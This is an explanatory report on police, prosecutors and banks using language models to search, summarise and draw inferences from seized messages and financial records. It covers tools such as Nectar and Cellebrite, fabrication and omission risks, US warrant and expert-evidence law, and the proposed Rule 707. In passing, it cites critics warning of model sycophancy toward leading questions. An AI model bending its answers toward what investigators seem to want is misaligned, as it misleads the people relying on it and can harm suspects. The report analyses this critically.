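# Language model inferences in criminal and financial investigations: reliability, disclosure and challenge

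## How language models are used on seized messages and bank records

Police forces, prosecutors, banks and intelligence agencies now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read material that arrives faster than people can read it. Much of it is bulk data, meaning communications or financial records that cover many people, or one person's whole digital life, and are mostly unrelated to any offence. The models search, translate and summarise these records. They also produce inferences, which are conclusions that no single record states, such as "these two people planned the transfer". An inference can help to solve a crime, but it can also put an innocent person under investigation, possibly without that person learning that software was involved.

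In a British fraud case, detectives investigating a gang that stole from cash machines seized around two dozen smartphones holding about 1.4 terabytes of data, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Used AI to Dig Through 1.4TB of Evidence*. They ran the data through Nectar, a system from the US company Palantir. The system translated more than 100,000 messages in a day, scanned texts and images for references to drugs, guns and cash machines, mapped the links between suspects and flagged almost 120 possible crimes. The detectives verified leads, interpreted the findings and made the arrests. Police said they use Nectar's output only during investigations and do not present it as evidence in court.

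The details fit a gang based in Romania that worked out of Luton. The BBC's *Gang jailed for stealing £700k from cash machines* reports that police made the first five arrests in December 2024, some of them at Luton Airport, and that six men later pleaded guilty and went to prison. By March 2026 nine men had been jailed, all after guilty pleas, according to the regional police unit's account on the Regional Organised Crime Unit (ROCU) network's website. The unit put the thefts at £700,000, while IBTimes UK put them at about £800,000. The unit's detective inspector spoke of "extensive work both here and overseas" and did not mention AI.

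Police probably obtained the phones when they made the arrests. If so, Nectar widened a case that detectives had already opened by other means, and did not identify the first suspects. The government's June 2026 announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, appears to refer to the same case but gives Nectar a larger role, crediting instant translation with "leading to the arrest of a serious organised crime gang". Every defendant pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the translations or the links. None of these accounts records how many of the 120 possible crimes turned out to be real.

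### One message, from phone to courtroom

Suppose one of the seized phones held a message in Romanian, sent late on a Tuesday: "you bring the tools on Thursday". The example is invented, but the steps used to process it are typical.

Forensic software first copies a phone's message databases, usually several for each app, and turns them into readable rows. Even a modest phone can hold thousands of tables. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) used a 13-gigabyte phone image with 2,864 databases and 5,870 tables. Apps change their storage with each update, so the software can misread a timestamp or skip a table without showing an error. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that 388 extraction programs all ran to completion on a public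 set of Android data, but 13 groups of output contained error traces. Bank records arrive in better order, as dates, amounts and account numbers, but a row identifies the account, not the person using it.

Indexing prepares the rows for search. Khatiwala and colleagues give each row an identifier, built from a digital fingerprint of the device, file path and database name, followed by the table and row number. Anyone who doubts an output can then check the original row. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step. If the software transcribes a voice note wrongly, every later search runs on the wrong words. If it splits a conversation in two, a message about tools may be separated from the earlier message about a leaking boiler that explains it.

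When a detective types a question, the model cannot read the whole archive to answer it, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. The limit is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At twenty tokens each, 100,000 messages come to two million tokens, twice what a window of one million would hold. A search step called retrieval therefore selects the records that best match the question, and the model works from those. If a relevant message ranks too low, the model answers without it, and the answer may not show that anything is missing. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers warns in The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* that an investigator who asks for a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car may miss evidence that is none of these.

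The model now writes its answer, perhaps "the two men arranged to bring burglary tools to Luton on Thursday", with a citation to the row. The supplied records don't mention Luton, so the model has fabricated that detail. Fabrication means giving a specific answer about something the records do not contain, and it is the clearest form of hallucination. The word "burglary" is an overstatement because it presents as established something the evidence at most suggests. A citation helps only if someone opens it and it leads to the right place. In a test by Das and colleagues, three models recovered all 27 facts the researchers had authorised for the report, but one of the three supplied no valid citations.

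When a detective copies a model's answer into a note, they may leave out a "possibly" or the fact that a model wrote the sentence. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of policing in England and Wales, cites a case in the West Midlands. Inaccurate intelligence had informed the 2025 decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match. The chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that an erroneous item about a match against West Ham came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force had believed it came from a Google search.

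A magistrate considering a warrant, or a prosecutor deciding on a charge, will often read the note without reading the messages on the phone. Prosecutors in England and Wales must judge whether the reliable, admissible evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, and by this point a guess about tools may look like evidence of preparation. Time can also be short. *Innovations in Natural Language Processing*, an article in a UK police science magazine, reports that South Korean police have 36 hours to apply for an arrest warrant. The article describes tests of language models, including one on more than 140,000 messages from phones seized in Korean drug investigations.

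At trial the defence can put the original message to a witness and ask what "tools" meant, but most cases end before trial. Calder and colleagues cite Ministry of Justice figures in which 73 per cent of magistrates' court cases and 61 per cent of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. The sentencing court may then rely on a police summary that repeats any earlier error. Whether the man with the leaking boiler can get the error corrected depends on contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of an inference, examine its basis and have it corrected.

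Bank transactions, unlike seized messages, are first reviewed by the bank. Monitoring software raises an alert about an account, an analyst gathers the customer's history, and the bank decides whether to report the matter to the authorities. A mistaken summary in that report can reach the police before any officer has seen the underlying payments.

### Five kinds of output

A checker's task depends on what the model produced. The five kinds of output below, all based on the same invented message, run from least to most inferential.

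| Kind of output | Example | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a record | "Row 42 of the messages table mentions tools." | Open the row |
| Extracting a field | "Sent on Tuesday at 23:40 from a number ending 417." | Compare it with the row, character by character |
| Translating or summarising | "He asks his friend to bring the tools on Thursday." | A Romanian speaker and the rest of the conversation |
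| Linking people or accounts | "The sender controls the account that received £2,000 on Friday." | Several records, and proof of who held the phone and the account |
| Concluding intent or guilt | "The two men planned Thursday's theft." | The whole of the evidence, including any innocent explanation |

Language models can make confident errors even in extraction, which looks mechanical. In an example from Khatiwala and colleagues, the phone's database holds an e-mail address beginning "heisenbergercarro", but the model's cleaned-up version begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence score of 10 out of 10. The difference may be a misprint in the paper, but in a live case two missing letters could lead police to somebody else's account.

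Linking and concluding are harder because the records may not contain the answer. Das and colleagues observe that files, metadata, timestamps and identifiers do not by themselves establish identity, intent, ownership or physical action. A model can still write a fluent sentence claiming any of these, and it looks much like a sentence that reports a phone number from the records.

### Who uses these tools

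Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose software police use to extract data from phones, put its Guardian Investigate platform on general sale in March 2026. Cellebrite (2026) said at the launch that investigators could use it to ask questions of their evidence, find links and build timelines across case files. *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones*, in Computer Weekly, describes further features that the company demonstrated. The platform flags when two people in regular contact suddenly stop calling each other, or when a phone goes into airplane mode. It also identifies a phone's owner by searching the open internet for the e-mail addresses linked to the phone's apps. These outputs are of the linking kind or close to it, and people stop calling each other or use airplane mode for many reasons.

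A Cellebrite manager told Computer Weekly that investigators would no longer have to wait for experts to review a device and send in a report. This saves time, but it also removes from the process the person best placed to notice that an extraction had failed.

Most of the evidence for how well the platform performs comes from Cellebrite and its partners. In a testimonial for the company, the sheriff's office in Brazoria County, Texas, wrote that the software summarised a device with 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the time people would need. One of the office's investigators belongs to Cellebrite's design partner programme. In August, Cellebrite (2026) listed successes for Genesis, a related product with a chat interface. In one, material that a manual review had missed gave investigators probable cause to arrest a suspect. The company does not identify the force or say how many queries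 produced nothing useful. It says that Genesis cites the underlying evidence and logs every query.

At least a dozen US law enforcement agencies, most of them rural, were using TimePilot, from the startup Tranquility AI, when The Record investigated it. Max Dorsey, a sheriff in South Carolina who uses it on a conspiracy case, said that he could not guarantee its accuracy and always went back to the source evidence. TimePilot interprets evidence as well as finding it. In a demonstration built on the Boston Marathon bombing, a user asks which leads about a suspect's travel to Russia need following up, and TimePilot lists steps that investigators should have taken and reasons why the trip was "particularly significant". Tranquility's marketing to prosecutors includes the line "Bring the receipts and get the pleas with TimePilot", but a faster plea leaves less time to check TimePilot's output.

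Cold-case units have adopted similar software. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* describes a five-year, $375,000 contract in Anchorage, Alaska, for a tool called Closure. It also reports that police in Redmond, Washington, and Wyomissing, Pennsylvania, use another tool, Longeye. Detectives load jail calls, interviews, photographs and old case files into one searchable collection. Anchorage's police chief said that a new detective could become familiar with a case file in hours instead of weeks. Closure can also propose alternative theories and suspects, so some of its output belongs at the most inferential end of the table, though its chief executive says the tool is meant to find material for people to verify.

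In Britain, the police data platform Nectar began as a pilot in Bedfordshire, and EMSOU's *Police pilot advanced data platform to tackle serious and organised crime* (2025) announced a second trial in the East Midlands, with Home Office funding. In 2025, one of the Bedfordshire system's data sources held more than 1,000 records on people who had not been charged with a crime, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*. The same article describes Prometheus, a police-built system that cross-references seized phone data with other police records. Police class it as "intelligence-only", which generally keeps its output out of court, and they decline to name the five forces that use it. PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million in funding over three years, plans to pilot tools for triaging, disclosing and summarising digital evidence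 in up to ten forces, and intends to extend them to every force in England and Wales in 2027.

Banks have used older forms of machine learning on financial crime for years and are now adding language models. An industry survey by Chartis Research found that nearly all banks use some kind of AI, most commonly traditional machine learning and language processing, and that 92 per cent plan to spend more on generative AI over the next two to three years. In May, FIS (2026), a supplier of banking software, and the AI company Anthropic announced the Financial Crimes AI Agent, a product for teams that handle alerts. FIS says that it will gather evidence from across a bank's systems, compare the activity with known patterns of laundering and pass the highest-risk cases to an investigator, cutting the work from hours to minutes. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first users. Such an agent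 determines which evidence the investigator sees first, even if the investigator makes the final decision.

### Which police tasks can change the course of a case

In a March 2026 study, Calder and colleagues asked how an error in one of these tools would affect what they call case progression, meaning whether a case goes forward when it should stop, or stops when it should go forward. They listed 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years. One is a community policing aid that answers officers' questions about policy. Five are part of intelligence work, including summarising documents, searching video and redacting text. Eight are part of the investigation itself, and one is part of the charging decision.

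The investigation tasks most directly affect what happens to a person. They include transcribing and translating interviews, drafting a witness statement from a transcript, finding where statements corroborate one another, and listing the points that the police still have to prove for a given offence. The charging task is writing the police report that summarises the case for the prosecutor. A small addition in any of these tasks can make a weak case look strong, or cause a sound case to fail if the defence finds the addition and uses it to attack the witness. During a trial of a statement-writing tool in Hertfordshire, the software wrote "a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her.

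The intelligence tasks affect investigations indirectly, by shaping what detectives look at. Calder and colleagues reasonably argue that a video search that misses some frames of a person on a bicycle may still be better than no search, if the footage would take weeks to watch and nobody would otherwise have watched it.

Of the 17 risks in the study, seven concern outputs, including omissions, inaccuracy, bias and uncertainty about whether to keep drafts. Three concern inputs, such as the wording of the question put to the model. Two concern evaluation, since there is often no agreed standard for a good summary. The remaining five concern engineering: an unreliable tool, a version that no longer exists by the time of trial, a supplier that has closed, tools that rely on one another's output, and a shortage of experts who can explain the technology. According to the study, codes of practice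 should in time deal with most of the engineering risks, but omission and inaccuracy are intrinsic to the technology, so better models will make them rarer without eliminating them. The study illustrates the risks with 42 examples, most of them plausible scenarios rather than recorded events, and does not estimate how often any of the risks occurs.

### Four views

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what should follow from them, and their positions fall into four groups.

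- On the lead-only view, a model's output may tell investigators where to look next, and only the records they find there may count as proof.
- On the validation view, nobody should rely on an output until someone has measured the method's error rates on cases with known answers, under conditions like those of actual use.
- On the disclosure view, the prosecution must tell the defence that a model played a part and hand over enough for the defence to test what it produced.
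- On the restriction view, some uses, such as searching bulk data for suspects or inferring intent, should stop altogether or go ahead only once investigators have met a legal threshold.

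## The view that outputs are only leads

Police chiefs, prosecutors and toolmakers mostly defend language models by arguing that their outputs are only leads. They start with the volume of data. Max Dorsey, a South Carolina sheriff who uses TimePilot, told The Record that it sorts "massive amounts of data that the human brain just cannot process", and that a single phone may hold a terabyte. McCord Larsen, a prosecutor in rural Idaho, has thousands of pictures and pages and hours of video to search, and said that TimePilot's answer to one question saved him hours.

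On this view, often nobody would read the material without a model. Sean Case, Anchorage's police chief, told Axios about "cases that get screened out because we just don't have the capacity". In a Cellebrite survey cited by Axios, nearly 70 per cent of investigators said they lacked the time to review all the digital data in their cases. If software helps police reopen some of the dropped cases, victims benefit, and so might a suspect whose phone holds evidence that clears him.

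On this view, when the model points to row 42, a detective reads that row, and the row becomes the evidence. If the model misread the row or invented it, the detective finds out and loses a few minutes. On this reasoning, a tool's errors waste police time but don't affect who goes to prison, so police can start using the tool before anyone has measured its error rate. Aaron Zelinger, the chief executive of Closure, told Axios that users must return to the original evidence every time, and described the product as "a bunch of 'Watsons' to help Sherlock Holmeses". Cellebrite writes on its website that if nobody can trace an AI insight to a specific extracted record, "it isn't evidence, it's a claim". Cellebrite is promoting its own product over general chatbots, but the principle applies to both.

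The argument works best when the output points to one record. To check a conclusion that someone is planning a theft, a detective has to work it out again from many records, which uses up much of the time the model saved.

### How US courts treat an unproven tip

Police have long acted on information they could not vouch for, and US courts have rules for this. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution allows a magistrate to issue a warrant only on probable cause, which the police set out in a sworn statement called an affidavit. Three Supreme Court decisions are especially relevant, but they apply to language models only by analogy because they concern a letter, a dog and a false affidavit.

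In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in Bloomingdale had received an anonymous letter about a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates. According to the letter, Sue would drive to Florida and fly home, and Lance would fly down and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. A detective confirmed that Lance had booked a flight. Federal agents watched him land, spend the night in a motel room registered to his wife and drive north the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

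The Court was inclined to agree that the letter alone would not have justified the search, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. The letter and the detective's work together were enough, even though Sue had come home by car. Lower courts had required a tip to pass separate tests of the informant's truthfulness and source of knowledge. The Court told magistrates instead to decide whether all the circumstances together show a "fair probability" of finding evidence. It still barred them from simply ratifying "the bare conclusions of others".

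If the informant were a model, "these two people planned the transfer" would be a bare conclusion, and a warrant based on it alone should fail. If the affidavit quoted the messages, its sufficiency would depend on what they said. To that extent, *Gates* supports the view that outputs are only leads. A model that cites its sources also has an advantage over an anonymous letter, because anyone with access can inspect the basis for its output.

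Corroboration is harder to apply to a model's output than to an informant's tip. The Court called *Draper v. United States* (1959) the classic case. An informant had predicted a man's train journey, clothes and fast walk. Once an officer had seen all of these for himself, he had reasonable grounds to believe the remaining detail, that the man was carrying heroin. Someone who knows that much about a man's plans may well know what is in his bag. But a model that finds a train ticket on a phone will get the journey right whether or not its inference about the bag is right. Confirming the innocent details shows that the model copied them correctly, but adds almost no support for its conclusion about guilt. That support has to come from records that bear directly on guilt, or from outside the phone.

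In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog named Aldo signalled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but found ingredients for methamphetamine. Florida's Supreme Court held that the state had to produce records of Aldo's performance in the field, including false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It considered controlled tests a better measure of reliability, because the testers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such tests, or the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested it, a court can presume that an alert gives probable cause. The defence may then challenge the tests or argue that the handler cued the dog.

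By the same reasoning, police could establish a model's reliability by testing it on phones whose contents the testers already know. Output from a model that passed might then justify a search on its own, before anyone had read the underlying record, which would give it more weight than "only a lead" suggests. The analogy is limited, though, because Aldo was trained for one task, detecting certain odours, whereas an investigator can ask a model anything. A high score for finding messages about money would not show that the model can infer intent from them. A leading question might also influence a model much as cueing influences a dog. Critics quoted by The Record warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want.

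The ruling also did not settle how good the tests must be. A commentary from the UNC School of Government, *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause*, observed that dog training appeared to be unregulated and might vary greatly between programmes. In *"Sniff up to snuff," says Supreme Court in Drug-detecting Dog Case*, the privacy group EPIC (2013) recounts its own argument to the Court that police should base investigative techniques on research, testing and data. Anyone who relies on *Harris* to defend a model accepts part of the case for validation.

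*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) concerns false statements in warrant affidavits. Two detectives swore that they had personally spoken to two people at Jerome Franks's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. His lawyer offered to call witnesses who would say that no such interviews had taken place. The Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing after making a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. If the defendant then proves the deliberate or reckless falsehood, and the rest of the affidavit does not establish probable cause, the court must void the warrant and exclude what the police found. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough, and neither is a lie by a private informant. Lower courts have extended the rule to omissions.

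Suppose a detective pastes a model's false claim, "the two men arranged to bring burglary tools to Luton", into an affidavit, believing it but not having opened the cited message. The defence could argue that the officer was reckless, because he knew that models fabricate and could have checked the message in seconds. A written lead-only policy would help the defence by showing that the force had warned him. If the court finds only negligence, the warrant stands. *Franks* therefore protects least against the most typical language model error, a plausible falsehood that an officer passes on in good faith.

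Warrant applications can also omit important facts. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a Florida man named Dillon alleges that an officer whose warrant application relied on a facial recognition match deliberately left out facts including the poor quality of the image and licence-plate data suggesting that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county at the time. An officer who works from a model's summary could omit equally important facts without ever having seen them.

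### Acting on an output before anyone has checked it

A wrong lead does little harm if it sends police to a record on a phone they already hold, but a great deal if it sends them to search somebody's home. Probable cause also requires much less than proof at trial, so an output that police would never show a jury can still help them obtain a warrant.

Defenders of the lead-only view can reply that this would be a misuse of leads and that courts already deal with it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud that followed a facial recognition match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The same month a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released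 a man accused of drink-driving, saying that an AI-generated police report made it impossible to determine probable cause (Hatchett, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, 2026). The judge left open the possibility that the case would return to court (ABC News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). County prosecutors then e-mailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, 2026).

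These rulings show that judges will not accept a machine's conclusion in place of facts. But both came after an arrest, and Osorio had already been to jail. According to his complaint, the detective's department had a lead-only rule at the time, which allowed the use of facial recognition to find leads but not to establish identity by itself.

Some leads never come before a magistrate. Cushing's *probable cause*, a collection of Techdirt posts, quotes a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass intelligence to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. The quoted passage does not mention language models, but any system that ranks people could supply leads in the same way. If the officer cites a traffic violation as the reason for the stop, the financial lead may never appear in the case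 file. A rule against using leads as proof does not protect a driver whose car the police search without finding anything.

### Reading the record after the summary

A detective reads in a model's output that two men "arranged to bring burglary tools", then opens the cited message and finds "you bring the tools on Thursday". The words match, so the detective marks the lead as verified. But the check confirms only that the message exists, and the detective was already thinking of burglary when reading the word "tools".

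Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a former public defender, told The Record that summarising hours of footage or pages of evidence "is really just editorializing". A related danger is automation bias, which *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* describes as excessive trust in a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. Cellebrite lists confirmation bias and premature conclusions among the dangers of putting evidence into public chatbots. Its remedy is to link each answer to the source record, which helps expose fabrication, but the summary's wording can still influence the reader.

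One could reply that people have the same effect on one another. A detective who inherits a case first reads a colleague's notes, which are also slanted. Software might even reduce the problem. Case told Axios that Closure's alternative theories help detectives to "tighten up loose ends" before trial.

This is a fair answer to the claim that detectives used to start with an open mind. But a colleague can explain why they wrote "burglary", and an alternative theory helps only if someone asks for it and takes it seriously. A force could have a second officer read the conversation without seeing the summary, but that would use up some of the time the software saves.

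### The records nobody opens

Checking the messages a model flags can reveal false alarms but not what the model missed. Suppose a model searches 100,000 messages and flags 200, and a conscientious detective reads all 200 in context. The detective will find any false leads among them, but the other 99,800 messages remain unread, and one of them may contain an innocent explanation, such as a leaking boiler that accounts for a suspect's tools.

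The Supreme Court observed the same gap with drug-detection dogs in *Harris*. When a dog fails to react to a car containing drugs, the mistake usually goes undetected because the officer has no reason to search. That mistake lets a guilty driver go, but a model may miss a message that would have cleared the suspect, and the police have little reason to look for it once they have a case that seems coherent. Ian Adams, a former police officer and researcher who has evaluated one of these products, called this the "quiet structural problem of omission" in an interview with The Record. He considers omission a major weakness and hallucination unlikely, but he is optimistic about the tools.

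Supporters of the lead-only view can reply that detectives didn't read all 100,000 messages before these tools either. They searched for keywords, read around the dates that mattered and left the rest. Prosecutors still have a duty to find and disclose evidence that helps the defence, as the chief executive of Allometric, another toolmaker, told The Record. The defence can use software too. One public defender's office is piloting Allometric's product, and a company called JusticeText sells defence lawyers a tool for transcribing and reviewing police video.

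The comparison with past practice is persuasive for a phone that nobody would otherwise have examined. It is weaker where a detective would once have read every message from the fortnight around the crime and now reads only those the model selected. Omissions are also harder to notice in a fluent summary of "the phone" than in a keyword search, where everyone can see which words the detective typed. Finding out how much a model misses requires validation, either by searching a sample of the unflagged records or by testing the model on material with known answers.

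### Whether people really do verify

The lead-only view assumes that before anyone acts on an output, a person opens the record and reads enough around it to notice a mistake. A policy can require this check, but it doesn't give investigators the time to do it. The checking would fall to the same investigators who told Cellebrite that they could not review all their data. Adams told The Record that the savings vendors promise never fully materialise, "because you can't safely shortcut the due diligence".

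There is a longer record of how police handle leads from facial recognition, which they are also supposed to check. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. One of those arrested was Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. The software's maker said that its product required independent corroboration by trained professionals. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear how much corroboration took place.

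## The view that outputs need validation like forensic methods

If investigators can't be relied on to check a model's output, someone needs to measure its error rate beforehand. Supporters of validation want more or less testing depending on what the output does. A search result that only points to a message needs little, because anyone can open the message. A statement that a conversation shows a drug deal is an opinion, and a human analyst who gave it in court would have to explain the method behind it. Supporters see no reason to ask less of software.

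The history of forensic science gives supporters of this view a strong example. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries how closely a hair from the scene resembled the defendant's. In 2015 the FBI reported that it had reviewed 268 trials in which examiners gave such testimony against a defendant, and had found erroneous statements in 96 per cent of them. The examiners were trained professionals, but they had claimed more than the method could support. Language models also produce overstated claims, and can do so across thousands of conversations in an afternoon.

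### Applying Rule 702 to a chat thread

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the opinion. Later amendments wrote this duty into the rule. The party offering the expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's four requirements.

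Suppose one man messages another asking for "two, same as last week", and the other replies with a price and "outside the gym at six". A language model classifies the thread as a record of a cocaine sale, and the prosecutor wants to show the jury this output.

Under part (a) of the rule, specialised knowledge must help the jury. Jurors can understand "outside the gym at six" without help. They may need help with slang, and courts often let experienced drug detectives explain it, so a model's reading of a code word might meet this requirement. The model's statement that the men are dealers adds only a conclusion that jurors could draw or reject themselves. Rule 704(b) separately bars experts in criminal trials from saying whether the defendant had the state of mind that the offence requires, so an output about intent would face an objection even if the model were reliable.

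Part (b) requires sufficient facts or data, so the judge would need to know which messages the retrieval step selected. If it selected six messages out of 400, the model may not have received the one from the previous week in which the men discuss concert tickets.

Part (c) requires the method to be reliable. The prosecutor would have to show that the model can tell drug sales from ordinary ones, which means testing it on threads whose real subject the testers know from other evidence. Many of those threads should be innocent exchanges about tickets, tools or protein powder that sound like drug deals.

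Part (d) requires the opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the case. A model that did well on English threads might do badly on Romanian slang, or when an officer asks it to "find the drug deals". The prosecutor would have to show that the model version, question and settings matched those in the tests, and would need records good enough to reproduce the output.

*Daubert* listed five considerations for judging a method, none of them decisive alone.

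| Consideration | What a judge might ask about the drug-deal claim |
|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone run the model on threads with known answers, including innocent ones? |
| Peer review and publication | Have independent researchers examined the results, or only the supplier and its customers? |
| Error rate | How often does it see a deal where there was none, and how often does it miss one? |
| Standards | Do fixed rules govern the model version, the wording of questions and what counts as a deal? |
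| General acceptance | Do specialists in the field accept this use, as opposed to police forces buying the product? |

The protection this gives depends on the judges who apply it. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Research Council observed that trial judges rarely excluded or restricted expert testimony offered by prosecutors.

### Proposed Rule 707

If the prosecutor in the example calls only the officer who typed the question and printed the answer, no expert testifies. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert relies on AI, but is "not clearly applicable" when the output is introduced alone or through a lay witness who merely "pressed the button".

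The committee drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. The published text, quoted in Mondaq's *Safeguarding the Courtroom from AI Generated Evidence*, covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that Rule 702 would govern if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". It was only a proposal, although Mondaq's article calls it "newly adopted".

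The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Nobody had commented by the November meeting, according to minutes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), but more than 70 written comments arrived later. The committee also held hearings on 15 and 29 January. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that five witnesses spoke at the first hearing and that lawyers were sceptical.

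Many of the objections concerned the term "machine-generated". The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that it would cover GPS metadata, surveillance footage and electronic health records, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026) reports. Her wording would suit evidence from seized phones well, because it would cover a language model's inference that a message arranged a drug sale but not the message's timestamp.

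Other critics thought the rule unnecessary. LexVisio reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. The Department of Justice argued similarly in a letter that the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". One Florida lawyer, in Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), rejected the comparison with experts, arguing that AI outputs are neither testimony nor human opinion. On the other side, the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

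The Department of Justice has an interest in the outcome, because it prosecutes federal crimes and the government owns some of the software at issue. In November its representative objected to a proposed note telling judges to consider whether independent researchers had validated a tool and could obtain licences to study it. She said the note would count against the government's proprietary software. It might, but a court needs independent error rates more when outsiders cannot examine the tool.

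Some opponents feared that the rule would backfire by encouraging parties to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warned that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". The American College of Trial Lawyers backed the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains.

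Other critics wanted a stricter or clearer rule. Williams (2026) argues that the draft does too little about bias and hallucination. One passage in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) urges the committee to write standards specifically for machines, so that readers do not each have to work out how terms meant for human experts apply to them.

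The committee had a redraft at its meeting on 7 May 2026. Furman describes a version that covered "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and required notice to the other side. That version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. The draft note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate as an example of such proof. Under the note, judges should also consider whether testers validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system.

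The note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, courts should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by showing how the developers trained the system and that validation studies found few errors. Nobody can yet fully trace how a large language model gets from a thread to a conclusion about cocaine, so under this draft, whether a court admitted that conclusion would depend mainly on measured error rates.

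The committee did not put the redraft out for comment, deciding instead to hear first from technology experts and lawyers at a mini-conference during its autumn meeting. When it made that decision, any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and large law firms, proposed that the event consider whether the other side can meaningfully challenge AI evidence at trial if the evidence passes the judge's test but there is no expert to cross-examine.

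The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes at which specialists from OpenAI and Meta were pessimistic about detecting them. A separate rule on deepfakes was still a working draft after the meeting. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Rule 707 remains a proposal, but a judge deciding whether an output is reliable could still ask the questions in its draft note.

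### Leads that never reach a trial

Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would apply only when a party offers an output as evidence. Under Federal Rule 1101, most of the evidence rules do not apply to grand juries, applications for arrest and search warrants, bail decisions or sentencing. The claim about the cocaine sale could therefore support a warrant, an indictment and a longer sentence without having to meet the standard for experts.

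Police can also keep an output out of court, as British forces do with Nectar. Or a detective may read the model's summary, accept the interpretation in it and testify to it as his own. No one would ask for the model's error rate in either situation.

Supporters of validation can answer that a force should have to test a model before using it on any case, as the drug dog in *Florida v. Harris* was tested. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code for England and Wales, in force since October 2023, already requires laboratories and police units to validate the forensic methods it covers before using them in casework. Courts may take a breach of the code into account.

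### The computer presumption in England and Wales

Despite that code, criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered the requirement unworkable. Parliament repealed it, and the older common-law presumption applied again.

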